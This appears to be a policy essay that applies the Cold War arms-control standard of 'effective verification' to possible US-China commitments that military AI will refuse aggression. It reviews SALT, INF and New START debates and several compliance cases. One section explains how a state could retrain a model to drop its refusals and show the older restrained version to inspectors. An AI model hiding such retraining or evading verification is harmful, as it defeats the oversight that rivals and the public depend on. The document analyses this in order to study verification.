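# Applying the arms control standard of effective verification to AI commitments against aggression

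## The arms control standard and the AI commitments it would cover

In the last years of the Cold War, the United States judged arms control treaties by the standard of effective verification. A treaty met this standard if the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if it missed smaller ones. Officials devised the standard for missiles, but it could also be applied to promises about artificial intelligence. If a state announced that its military AI systems would refuse to plan, start or carry out aggression, its rival would have to decide whether to rely on that promise. Aggression here means roughly an armed attack on another country that self-defence does not justify.

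A rival that relies on an anti-aggression commitment might keep fewer forces on alert, or train the same refusal into its own systems. If the commitment is false, or later stops being true, the rival has given something up for nothing and may not find out until an attack is under way. Disbelieving an honest commitment is also wasteful, because both sides keep paying for forces they could have done without. Since such a commitment is easy to announce, the rival needs some way to check it.

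### What the standard requires

Paul Nitze gave one of the clearest statements of the standard in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on December 15, 1987. A week earlier, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, including the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Europe and Asia. Nitze had led the American delegation when the talks began in 1981 and was by then Reagan's special adviser on arms control. The CIA's declassified file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) contains the text of his speech.

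Nitze said that the United States negotiates arms control to limit an adversary's military capabilities, and that verification is meant to ensure a treaty does this. Washington therefore wanted to know that the Soviets had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if they had, to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". The Reagan administration called this "effective verification", a term it used in place of the 1970s' "adequate verification".

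The definition has three parts, and a treaty can fail on any of them. First, the standard concerns only significant breaches, meaning those large enough to change what the violator could achieve in a war or a crisis. Second, the injured state must detect the breach with enough confidence to act. Third, detection must come early enough for that state to cancel the violator's benefit, for example by deploying forces of its own.

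Nitze illustrated the standard with the INF Treaty. He said the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere on their territory. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviets could not keep up a militarily significant capability without testing the hidden missiles, training troops to operate them and maintaining the necessary bases, all of which American intelligence would notice. He therefore concluded that the treaty met the standard.

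The argument depends on the fact that the steps between owning a missile and being able to fight with it are slow, large and visible from outside. The treaty added inspections at the points where cheating would have been easiest. American inspectors could count the declared missiles, watch the Soviets destroy them, return to the old sites at short notice and monitor the plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, that had assembled the SS-20. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and checked every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

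Nitze also said that START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons then under negotiation, would need more intrusive inspection than INF because it would limit the number of weapons, whereas INF banned them. A single missile seen in the wrong place proves a violation of a ban, but inspectors checking a limit have to know the total. An anti-aggression commitment looks harder to check than either, because it would allow any number of AI systems and forbid only certain actions by them.

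### Monitoring, verification and the right to look

Monitoring is gathering information about what another state is doing, and verification is judging from that information whether the state is complying. The two terms are often used together, but people who agree about the information can disagree about whether it shows compliance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a December 2011 report for the US Congress, divides the process into five components. The first is treaty language, which defines what the monitoring state should look for. Monitoring systems then collect data, and analysts sort it, compare sources and build a picture that is always unclear in places. The fourth component is evaluation, in which political leaders decide whether the picture shows compliance or violation and whether an ambiguous activity poses an unacceptable risk.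 The last is resolution, in which a state that suspects a breach can ask for an explanation, adjust its own forces to offset the gain or, in the extreme, leave the treaty. The report describes evaluation as an essentially political process, and verification as almost always a matter of judgement.

In the INF debate, for example, the Soviets declared 650 SS-20 missiles, and Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the figure. But a February 1988 *New York City Tribune* clipping in the CIA file reports that the Pentagon's leaders were divided, with one camp convinced that the treaty would leave the Soviets a substantial covert force. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency had come under pressure to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force. The story is secondhand and may be slanted, but it is a useful corrective to Nitze's claim that the treaty passed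 the test, which he made while campaigning for ratification.

Most of the information for such judgements came from what the treaties call national technical means. These are a state's own methods of monitoring another country from outside its territory, chiefly photographic satellites, radar and the interception of signals. The Congressional Research Service points out that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty, because they want the intelligence. On-site inspections and data exchanges exist only because a treaty provides for them, but they can become routine. In the first eleven months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the Americans carried out 16 inspections and the Russians 17.

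A satellite is of little use if the other side blinds it or builds a roof over its target. Negotiators therefore wrote two kinds of rule to protect national technical means. A non-interference clause forbids each party to obstruct the other's monitoring, and a concealment clause forbids deliberately hiding things to defeat that monitoring. By accepting these rules, states agreed to allow spying they had previously only tolerated.

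Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten non-interference clauses and seven prohibitions on concealment in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. All seventeen were in bilateral treaties, among them the ABM Treaty and SALT I of 1972, the INF Treaty and START. This is an encouraging precedent for a commitment between the United States and China alone, since two rivals have repeatedly agreed to let each other monitor compliance. The database contains no such precedent for a commitment among many states.

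How far the precedent applies to AI is less certain. The old clauses protected the observation of things that a camera or an antenna could detect. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what the models inside it would refuse to do. A ban on concealment is also hard to apply to AI. A state has few innocent reasons to cover a missile silo, whereas every owner of a valuable AI model has a very good reason to encrypt it and guard it against theft.

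### How a model comes to refuse, and how that can change

An AI model of the kind that now writes software or drafts operational plans is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a request, into an output, such as a plan. Training sets the weights. A computer gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has a great deal of knowledge and skill but no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

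The model learns to refuse in a further round of training. Developers write requests the model should refuse and pair them with suitable refusals. They also have the model produce its own answers, which people or other models score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After enough of this, the model declines requests similar to those used in training, including many that nobody wrote down.

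For an anti-aggression commitment, the examples might include an order to draft a first strike on a neighbour that has attacked nobody, which the model should refuse. They would also have to include defensive tasks that the model should help with, because no army will buy a system that won't help it when it is invaded. The two are sometimes hard to distinguish, since a plan for destroying an enemy's air defences may look much the same whichever side started the war.

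Training a model to refuse aggression produces a tendency spread over a great many weights and mixed up with everything else the model has learned, so an inspector cannot check for it by finding a single line in the file. Evaluators learn about the tendency mostly by giving the model tasks and watching what it does. Developers can also add limits outside the weights, such as a separate program that screens requests and blocks some of them, or permissions that keep the model from sending orders to weapons. Here, a restraint is any trained disposition or technical limit that makes an AI system refuse to take part in aggression. Limits outside the weights are easier to inspect than trained dispositions but also easier to remove, since the owner can switch off the screening program.

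Retraining is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. The procedure that added a model's refusals can also remove them. The owner writes examples in which the model does as it is told, then trains it on them. The resulting model keeps nearly all of its skill but is no longer reluctant. Retraining costs far less than building a new model and can take days rather than months. The owner can also keep the earlier file, show that version to visitors, and run the retrained one in its command posts.

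The hardware stays the same throughout. The same chips can run the restrained model and then the retrained one, in the same building and on the same power supply. Unlike bringing back Nitze's hidden missiles, the Soviet SS-20s, which required flight tests, crews and bases, getting an AI to stop refusing takes a set of examples and some computer time. A state may still need exercises and new operating procedures before its forces can use the change, and those might be visible, but satellite photographs would not show the change itself.

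Arms control has faced a similar problem before. In the same speech, Nitze mentioned that the number of cruise missiles a heavy bomber carries can readily change from one day to the next. Negotiators attributed a fixed number of missiles to each type of bomber and counted the bombers instead of tracking their loads. The same reasoning would suggest monitoring chips and data centres, which are hard to hide, rather than the models that run on them. But it only partly applies to AI. Counting bombers works because the treaty was about quantity, and more bombers mean more cruise missiles. The number of chips a state owns limits how much AI it can run, but doesn't affect whether that AI would refuse to help with an invasion.

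### What the United States and China have promised

The United States and China have made several statements about AI and military force since 2024. The first came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

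After Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The plan became more specific with Xi's state visit to Washington that September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an intergovernmental dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, but called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

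Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the ministry's longer account of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). That was Xi's own position, and the ministry did not include it among the eight joint outcomes. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

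The incident channel is meant for warnings, not verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel helps when a model does something its owner did not intend and the owner wants the other side to know. A state that had deliberately retrained its models would have no reason to report it. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She writes that they have no means of enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control.

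The statement closest to the conduct of war followed in November 2026. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent discussed their agreement on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the two presidents had agreed that people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

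The first version covers any military decision that an AI system makes, which would include an air-defence battery choosing its target in a few seconds. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not explain what makes an action major or describe any way of checking compliance. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

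The Chinese account of the same meeting is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as something Xi called for, whereas Bessent had described an agreement. Perhaps the presidents did agree on what Bessent described and Beijing chose not to publicize it, or perhaps Bessent made a general remark sound more specific than it was. Either way, a rival that wanted to hold China to the understanding would have trouble producing a text of it, and verification first requires treaty language.

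All of these statements concern human control, and none of them promises that AI will refuse to take part in aggression. Human control determines who makes the decision. If a president orders an unprovoked invasion and AI systems plan it, pick the targets and guide the drones, a human was involved throughout, and the state has fully kept the November understanding. An anti-aggression commitment would require those systems to refuse the president's order.

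A promise to keep an AI system under human control can conflict with a promise that it will refuse certain orders. A general could fairly complain that a system that refuses his orders is not under his control. A government that wanted both would have to argue that humans exercised control when they decided what the system would refuse, and that nobody may reverse that decision during a crisis. The two promises would also need different evidence. A rival could check human control by studying command procedures, such as who has to approve a launch and whether the equipment can fire without approval. To check a refusal, it would have to learn how a particular set of weights behaves and whether the other side's forces are running those weights.

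## The view that catching significant violations in time is enough

Any method of checking whether a rival's AI still refuses aggression would miss some cheating. American officials in the 1970s knew the same was true of checks on missiles. Those who defended arms control argued that cheating small enough to escape notice would also be too small to change who won a war or who backed down in a crisis, so a treaty could still be worth having even if some cheating went undetected.

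Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, made this argument in 1979 when he asked the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. He said the Soviets faced a "double bind". Any cheating small enough to go undetected would have no military significance, so it would hardly be worth the political risk. If they cheated enough to affect the military balance, the United States would find out in time to act. Allan Krass quoted the testimony in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, had made much the same case in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in Scientific American in February 1979.

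The double bind holds if the smallest violation that monitoring would reliably catch in time is smaller than the smallest violation that would matter militarily, because the United States then catches every violation that matters. If it is larger, a violator can commit a violation between the two sizes and gain a military advantage without anyone noticing. Supporters of SALT II therefore had to show that American intelligence could detect fairly small programmes and that fairly large violations would not upset the military balance.

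### From "adequate" to "effective"

Richard Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress amended the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency so that any arms agreement needed "adequate verification". The House had proposed "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought that word was less ambiguous.

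According to an agency publication, adequacy depends on how hostile the two states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. The same satellites could therefore be adequate for one treaty but not for another. Officials under Nixon, Gerald Ford and Carter called a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond effectively.

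At a Senate hearing, one senator told Brown that the word "adequate" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband told her he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would "depend upon the alternative offered".

Tolerating some cheating can be defended in the same way. The alternative to SALT II was no treaty, and without one the Soviets could have built more missiles and hidden them more freely. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reached a similar conclusion in *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979). It expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity in the text, but found that the treaty would still make the forces it limited easier to monitor overall.

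Paul Warnke, director of the arms control agency, set out the official reasoning in a February 1978 report to the Senate, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He conceded that the Soviets might get away with some cheating in certain areas, but said it would not alter the strategic balance, given America's own weapons programmes. Without a treaty, the United States would have to match or counter a larger Soviet force, probably with no net gain in security.

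The Reagan administration then brought back the word the Senate had rejected. Eugene Rostow, its first director of the arms control agency, said that the United States would no longer seek only limits that satellites and other national technical means could check. It would choose limits that mattered strategically and then work out how to verify them. He also wanted rules that made ambiguous situations less likely, whereas the old standard had required only timely detection of real threats.

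Krass thought the new word, "effective," was "little more than a semantic and symbolic device" for breaking with earlier administrations. He was at least partly right, since the definition of effective verification that Nitze gave two years after Krass's book came out is nearly the same as the test Carter's officials had used. But the Reagan administration required different evidence. The INF Treaty put American inspectors on Soviet soil, while SALT II had relied on national technical means.

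### The military doctrines behind the words

According to Krass's SIPRI chapter, the dispute over verification stemmed from a disagreement about what nuclear weapons are for. Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation to the first SALT talks, thought their main purpose was to deter the other side from using its own. Under this doctrine, known as assured destruction, a state needs enough weapons to retaliate devastatingly after any attack. Once it has them, an opponent with a somewhat larger arsenal cannot credibly threaten it, and it can tolerate even substantial shifts in the balance.

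Other strategists believed that an advantage in numbers was useful for coercion even when both sides could retaliate. A government that looked weaker might give way in a crisis, so a modest secret deployment could matter without anyone firing a missile.

These camps disagreed about the threshold M, the smallest violation that matters. They could have agreed on exactly what American satellites could see and still disagreed about whether SALT II was verifiable. Krass found that believers in assured destruction tended to accept Brown's double bind, while believers in the value of superiority tended to reject it.

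Krass sided with Brown. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the SIPRI book, he wrote that nearly forty years of experience supported timely detection of militarily significant violations as "the only standard of adequacy capable of maintaining a workable verification system".

Krass's reasons were mostly practical. If a government tells its analysts to catch every breach, they have to watch more closely and treat weaker signals as suspicious, which produces more false alarms. Each accusation strains relations, even when the accused state later gives a good explanation. Analysts can also never prove that no cheating has taken place, however closely they look. A standard based on military significance is one they can meet, and it moves the political argument to military doctrine, where Krass thought it belonged.

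This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but it doesn't show that the more tolerant standard can survive politically. Krass himself pointed out that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported good Soviet compliance with SALT, and that the Reagan administration looked at the same evidence and emphatically rejected the treaties.

### Four chances to catch a new weapon

The case for tolerance also needed D to be small. In June 1979, Thomas Milburn, a professor of psychology and public policy at Ohio State University, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral candidate in political science there, tried to put a number on the chance of detection. They wrote the testimony on verification for a mock Senate hearing on SALT II, published as the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They called verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant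 violation.

A new strategic weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment. Milburn and Watman judged that the United States had a fair to excellent ability to detect covert work at every stage except research, so the Soviets would have to hide the other four. Suppose that American intelligence had only an even chance of noticing each one, which they considered much too pessimistic. The chance of missing all four would then be

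0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. That leaves a 94 per cent chance of catching the programme somewhere. They added that a major weapons programme takes at least ten years from research to deployment, so the warning would probably come early.

On the same figures, the chance of first catching the programme is 50 per cent during development, 25 per cent during testing and 12.5 per cent during production. The United States would therefore have a nearly 88 per cent chance of finding out before deployment began.

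Multiplying the four figures is valid only if the stages are independent, meaning that missing one stage makes the United States no more likely to miss the next. Milburn and Watman never stated this assumption, and there are reasons to doubt it. A state that has hidden the development of a missile has probably learned something about hiding its tests. Analysts who have wrongly concluded that no programme exists may explain away later signs of one.

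The table below keeps an even chance of missing the first stage but lets each miss raise the chance of missing the next.

| Chance of missing a stage after missing the one before | Chance of missing all four |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent stages) | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 (one miss guarantees the rest) | 0.50 |

A moderate correlation is enough to raise a 6 per cent chance of escape to roughly one in four. Adding stages does not always help. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the Soviets have a way to hide from every sensor, their chance of escape is at least one in ten, however many stages the programme has.

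The best defense of Milburn and Watman is that the sensors failed in different ways. Cloud blocks an ordinary camera but not radar. Infrared sensors work at night and can see through some camouflage, though with less detail. Other satellites intercepted the data that test missiles sent back to their designers, while radars tracked the flights. A trick that worked against one sensor might not work against another. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned that concealment and deception could degrade American monitoring as a whole. It also recalled the earlier "missile gap", when analysts badly misjudged the size of the Soviet force. Treating failures as independent was probably a fair approximation for the equipment, but a worse one for the analysts who interpreted its data.

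The 6 per cent figure also applies only to new weapons. A state that builds more copies of an existing missile can skip development and testing, so it has to hide only production and deployment. With even odds of detection at each stage, its chance of escape rises to 25 per cent. Milburn and Watman accepted that this kind of cheating was easier, and that the Soviets might secretly deploy about 100 extra intercontinental missiles of an existing type. SALT II was to allow each side 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, so 100 more would have exceeded the limit by a little over 4 per cent. At these odds, each stage a violator can skip doubles its chance of escape. This makes violations of AI commitments harder to catch, because retraining an existing model skips most of the work of building one.

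Deterrence may not need high odds of detection, however. In his report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee volume, Warnke noted that a chance of detection slightly below 50 per cent counted as "low confidence" for American monitors but would probably look like "high risk" to a Soviet planner. The planner had to consider how the United States might respond if it found out, which could include abandoning the treaty and using its larger industrial base to build more weapons. He also did not know exactly what American intelligence could see. Warnke added that cheating on several provisions at once would make discovery much more likely. Deterrence of this kind works only if the planner believes that discovery will bring a response, and if he has more to lose from that response than he could gain by cheating.

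### Why a hidden missile is not yet a force

SALT II's defenders could count on the Soviets having to test a new weapon. The INF Treaty posed a harder problem, because the Soviets already had the SS-20. They could skip every stage in Milburn and Watman's calculation by keeping some missiles back.

Nitze answered, in the speech in the CIA file, that American intelligence would still notice the testing, training and basing that hidden missiles need. An army that never fires its missiles cannot know whether they still work, and troops who never practise with them may fail in combat. The country hiding the missiles would know this and would hesitate to build a war plan around such a force.

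Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, had used similar reasoning ten years earlier. At a closed hearing in November 1977, Senator John Glenn worried that the Soviets could take a missile built to carry 50 or 75 warheads and test it with only four or five. American sensors would detect a legal test but not the missile's full capacity. Vance replied that someone would then have to go to war with an untested system, which he called "a terribly big risk for anybody to take".

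William Colby, a former director of the CIA, presented this view to the Senate in February 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA Chief Hails INF Pact Verification* reports that he admitted the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but said "It is not possible to hide an effective military force."

Nitze's argument has a weak point, which Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's chief opponent, came close to raising in the same hearings. The SS-20's launch canister was nearly identical to that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. If a permitted weapon looks like a forbidden one, a state may be able to use it as cover for transporting, maintaining and training with the forbidden one. Nitze's argument therefore holds only if the supporting activities are distinguishable from legal ones as well as visible.

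A handful of hidden SS-20s could count as an insignificant violation, even though one nuclear missile could destroy a city. The INF Treaty left the Soviets with their intercontinental missiles, so the hidden SS-20s would have added little to the damage the Soviets could already do. NATO was to keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the treaty took effect, as Nitze told his audience. If both sides had been giving up all their nuclear weapons, the same few missiles could have decided a war.

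### Forces that could absorb a surprise

Nitze had been more worried about Soviet missiles in 1977, when he was one of SALT II's best-known critics. At the November hearing, a senator cited to Vance Nitze's calculation that the proposed treaty would allow the Soviets by 1985 to hit about 90 per cent of American missile silos with fewer than half of their warheads.

Vance called this an unfair assessment because it compared only the two sides' land-based missiles. But he had already told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that SALT II would probably not stop the Soviets from eventually being able to threaten the silos. He did not think they would attack, since the United States would still have its missile submarines and bombers and could devastate Soviet cities in return. If the United States could still retaliate after an attack of that size, it could also retaliate after one that a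 treaty violation had enlarged by a few dozen missiles.

The 2010 debate over New START centered on the same question. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In *New START Verification*, an assessment for the Arms Control Association, Thielmann (2010) judged the treaty effectively verifiable. The treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on individual missiles, and gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the Votkinsk plant, so that American satellites had a better chance of observing the move.

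New START also dropped some of the more elaborate checks in the original START treaty of 1991, and Thielmann defended the change. He wrote that American satellites and other technical means had improved, and that the United States knew much more about Russia's forces than it had during the Cold War. He added that Russia's military was much weaker and that relations were better. Those last two reasons concern how much harm a missed violation would do, not how well the United States could observe one.

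Robert Gates, then defence secretary, was more explicit, telling the Senate that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating or breakout under New START. He credited both the treaty's verification measures and the survivability and flexibility of American forces. American submarines at sea would survive however many extra warheads Russia deployed, because Russia would not know where to aim them.

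The need to keep forces survivable also limits monitoring. Thielmann noted that each side needs to know how many missile submarines and mobile missiles the other has, but should not be able to follow them from day to day. If it could, it might use a first strike to destroy the forces that made incomplete transparency tolerable.

New START expired in February 2026. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. That removed most of the monitoring Gates had relied on, but the submarines are still hard to find.

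### The conditions that made the standard work

The case for tolerating small violations relied on four conditions: the objects could be counted, programmes took a long time, their stages were visible, and military forces were robust. Cold War treaties did not always meet these conditions, and negotiators sometimes had to design the limits to satisfy them.

Countable objects gave both sides something definite to check. SALT I limited missile launchers rather than missiles or warheads, partly because the United States could monitor launchers, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Whether a missile carried multiple warheads was hidden, so SALT II counted every missile of a type as carrying them if either side had tested that type with them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the United States could monitor most of the treaty's numerical limits with high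 or high-moderate confidence. Limits on what a weapon could do were far harder to monitor, and the committee had only low confidence in monitoring some provisions.

Gaps in monitoring did less harm because weapons programmes took years. In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had collected data on Soviet missile tests. *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (New York Times, 1979) reports Brown's estimate that the United States would need about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II, and until 1983 or 1984 to recover all of it. He did not think the gap decisive, since a new or modified Soviet intercontinental missile would need about twenty test flights over several years. The United States could miss some of them and still judge the programme as a whole. A one-year gap would be far more serious if the violation took only a month.

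Even in the 1970s, some weapons went through few stages that monitors could see. Designers could trust a cruise missile without flying it anywhere near its full range, so tests did not reveal that range. Milburn and Watman of the Mershon Center conceded that the United States could not verify the range. In the conclusion of the SIPRI book, Krass warned that weapons were becoming smaller, more mobile and harder to recognize, and that some could carry out several kinds of mission. If this continued, he wrote, monitoring technology would not keep up with them. He proposed banning tests while such weapons were still in development, because a ban on deployment would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to verify.

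Robust forces made up for what monitoring missed, provided the treaty left the United States free to strengthen them. Warnke's report accepted uncertainty on the condition that SALT II not unduly restrict the American programmes that might be needed as a hedge. Missing so much would have been too dangerous for a state with only a few weapons, or with weapons its rival could find and destroy.

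## The view that no violation should be tolerated

Brown's double bind works only if the United States responds to serious violations it detects. More than ten years before the first SALT agreements, Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later held a senior Pentagon post under Reagan, had questioned whether it would. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), an article in Foreign Affairs, Iklé argued that the risk of discovery does not by itself deter a state from cheating. The state must fear that the harm from the victim's reaction will outweigh the gain from the violation. He also predicted that democracies "might experience serious political difficulties in reacting effectively".

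Iklé's RAND paper *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) sorted the possible reactions to a violation. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might respond politically. It might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that. The difference between the last two matters because a violator that faces only restoration ends up roughly where it would have been with no treaty, so it has lost little by trying.

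In November 1987, a month before the INF Treaty was signed, Robin Ranger of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, opened a talk by quoting Iklé's prediction. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987) supported the prediction with cases from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. In 1936 the Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an accidental explosion. The British measured her and found that she was at least 10 per cent over the 10,000 tons that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed. Britain had strong evidence of a violation, but it wanted better relations with Italy and Italy's signature on a new naval treaty, so after much discussion it did not even protest.

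Germany's violations were larger. While negotiating a naval agreement with Britain in 1935, German officers revealed that two ships under construction displaced more than three times what the Versailles Treaty permitted. Britain signed the agreement anyway. When specialists in British naval intelligence later doubted the German figures for the battleship Bismarck, their superiors, one of whom had helped to negotiate the agreement, accepted a German admiral's denial. The Bismarck was about 20 per cent over the limit.

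Ranger picked these cases to make his point, and Britain had reasons for caution that had little to do with arms control, including a strong wish to avoid war. But the cases do show that a government can have excellent evidence and still do nothing. Ranger also described a democracy that did respond. In the 1930s Congress authorised new American battleships on condition that another treaty party started building first. President Franklin Roosevelt found that one had, and the United States built two. Congress had settled the response beforehand, so nobody had to assemble a majority for it after the violation.

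Ranger wanted similar arrangements for the INF Treaty. Congress would fund in advance the weapons needed to answer a Soviet violation, and the United States would continue each stage of its reductions only if the president certified Soviet compliance and two-thirds of the Senate agreed. The flaw in the second idea was that thirty-four senators who disliked the treaty could have stopped the reductions without any Soviet violation.

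### How a threshold might invite cheating

Iklé's argument applies to any standard of verification. The Heritage critics went further and argued that a standard based on military significance makes cheating more likely.

One of their reasons was that small violations add up. A state could commit five different violations, each just under the threshold of significance M, and gain almost 5M if the violations reinforced one another. Reagan's officials reasoned this way about Soviet missile defences. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Reagan's 1985 reports to Congress listed several suspicious activities, including an illegally placed radar, tests of mobile components and upgrades to anti-aircraft missiles. The administration was unsure whether some of these were violations, but it concluded that together they suggested the Soviet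 Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles, which the 1972 ABM Treaty prohibited.

That defence never appeared, and America's NATO allies had not found the argument convincing. Still, the logic is sound, and the official standard later took account of it. When Secretary of State James Baker presented the START treaty to the Senate in 1992, he repeated Nitze's definition of effective verification but added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations, as Hafemeister notes in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Applying a threshold to the total of all violations, rather than to each one separately, meets much of the objection, provided that someone keeps track of the small violations.

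The critics also thought that a threshold gives officials an excuse to overlook violations. Before a government can act on a violation, it has to decide that the violation is significant, and officials negotiating the next treaty have a reason to decide that it isn't. According to Ranger, the State Department's Policy Planning Council recommended in May 1987 that the administration ignore or play down past Soviet violations to help the INF Treaty through the Senate.

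Ambiguous evidence makes cheating easier. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, another Heritage paper, pointed out that most evidence of violations is sketchy, and that analysts hesitate to allege one without proof that satellites seldom provide. American intelligence did not know whether the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads or at least fourteen, and it was not sure that the SS-25 carried only one. Dewey thought that such uncertainties compounded each other. A state that wants to cheat may therefore not need to hide its actions if they could have an innocent explanation.

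Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, made these arguments in the debate over New START. She conceded that no verification is perfect and that cheating on some agreements hardly matters, so even some in the strict camp would tolerate a violation if the stakes were low enough. But in *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) argued that cheating becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, because each hidden weapon is then a larger share of the total. She also warned that a poorly verified treaty can leave a country less safe than no treaty, because a government that feels protected will put less effort into other defences.

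DeSutter expected few violations of New START, but only because she thought its terms were too loose for the United States to prove any. She dismissed the unique identifiers on Russian missiles, which Thielmann had counted among the treaty's strengths, as "verification by paint". She argued that Russia would apply the markings itself, satellites could not read them, and inspectors might not notice if someone repainted them. Her broader point was that a clean compliance record can come from vague rules as well as good behaviour.

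### How long three violations lasted

Three violations by Moscow allow a test of these arguments, because enough is now public to date each one from start to finish. In the table, an "answer" is the first step beyond accusations and talks between diplomats, and identifying that step is partly a matter of judgement.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Soviet biological weapons | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|---|
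| Violation began | 1981 or 1982 | March 1975 | Mid-2000s |
| Detected | July 1983 | Suspected early 1980, confirmed October 1989 | 2008 |
| Publicly charged | January 1984 | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| Answered | May 1986 | 1990 | December 2017 |
| Start to detection | 1 to 2 years | 5 years to suspicion, 14½ to confirmation | About 3 years |
| Detection to charge | 6 months | About 4 years from suspicion | About 6 years |
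| Charge to answer | 2 years 4 months | About 6 years | 3 years 5 months |
| Start to answer | 4 to 5 years | About 15 years | About 12 years |

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors for a national missile defence. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, facing north-east across its own territory. Although one of the radar's two buildings was to be 270 feet tall, American satellites took a year or more to find it. Dewey explained the delay by saying that American intelligence had no reason to look there.

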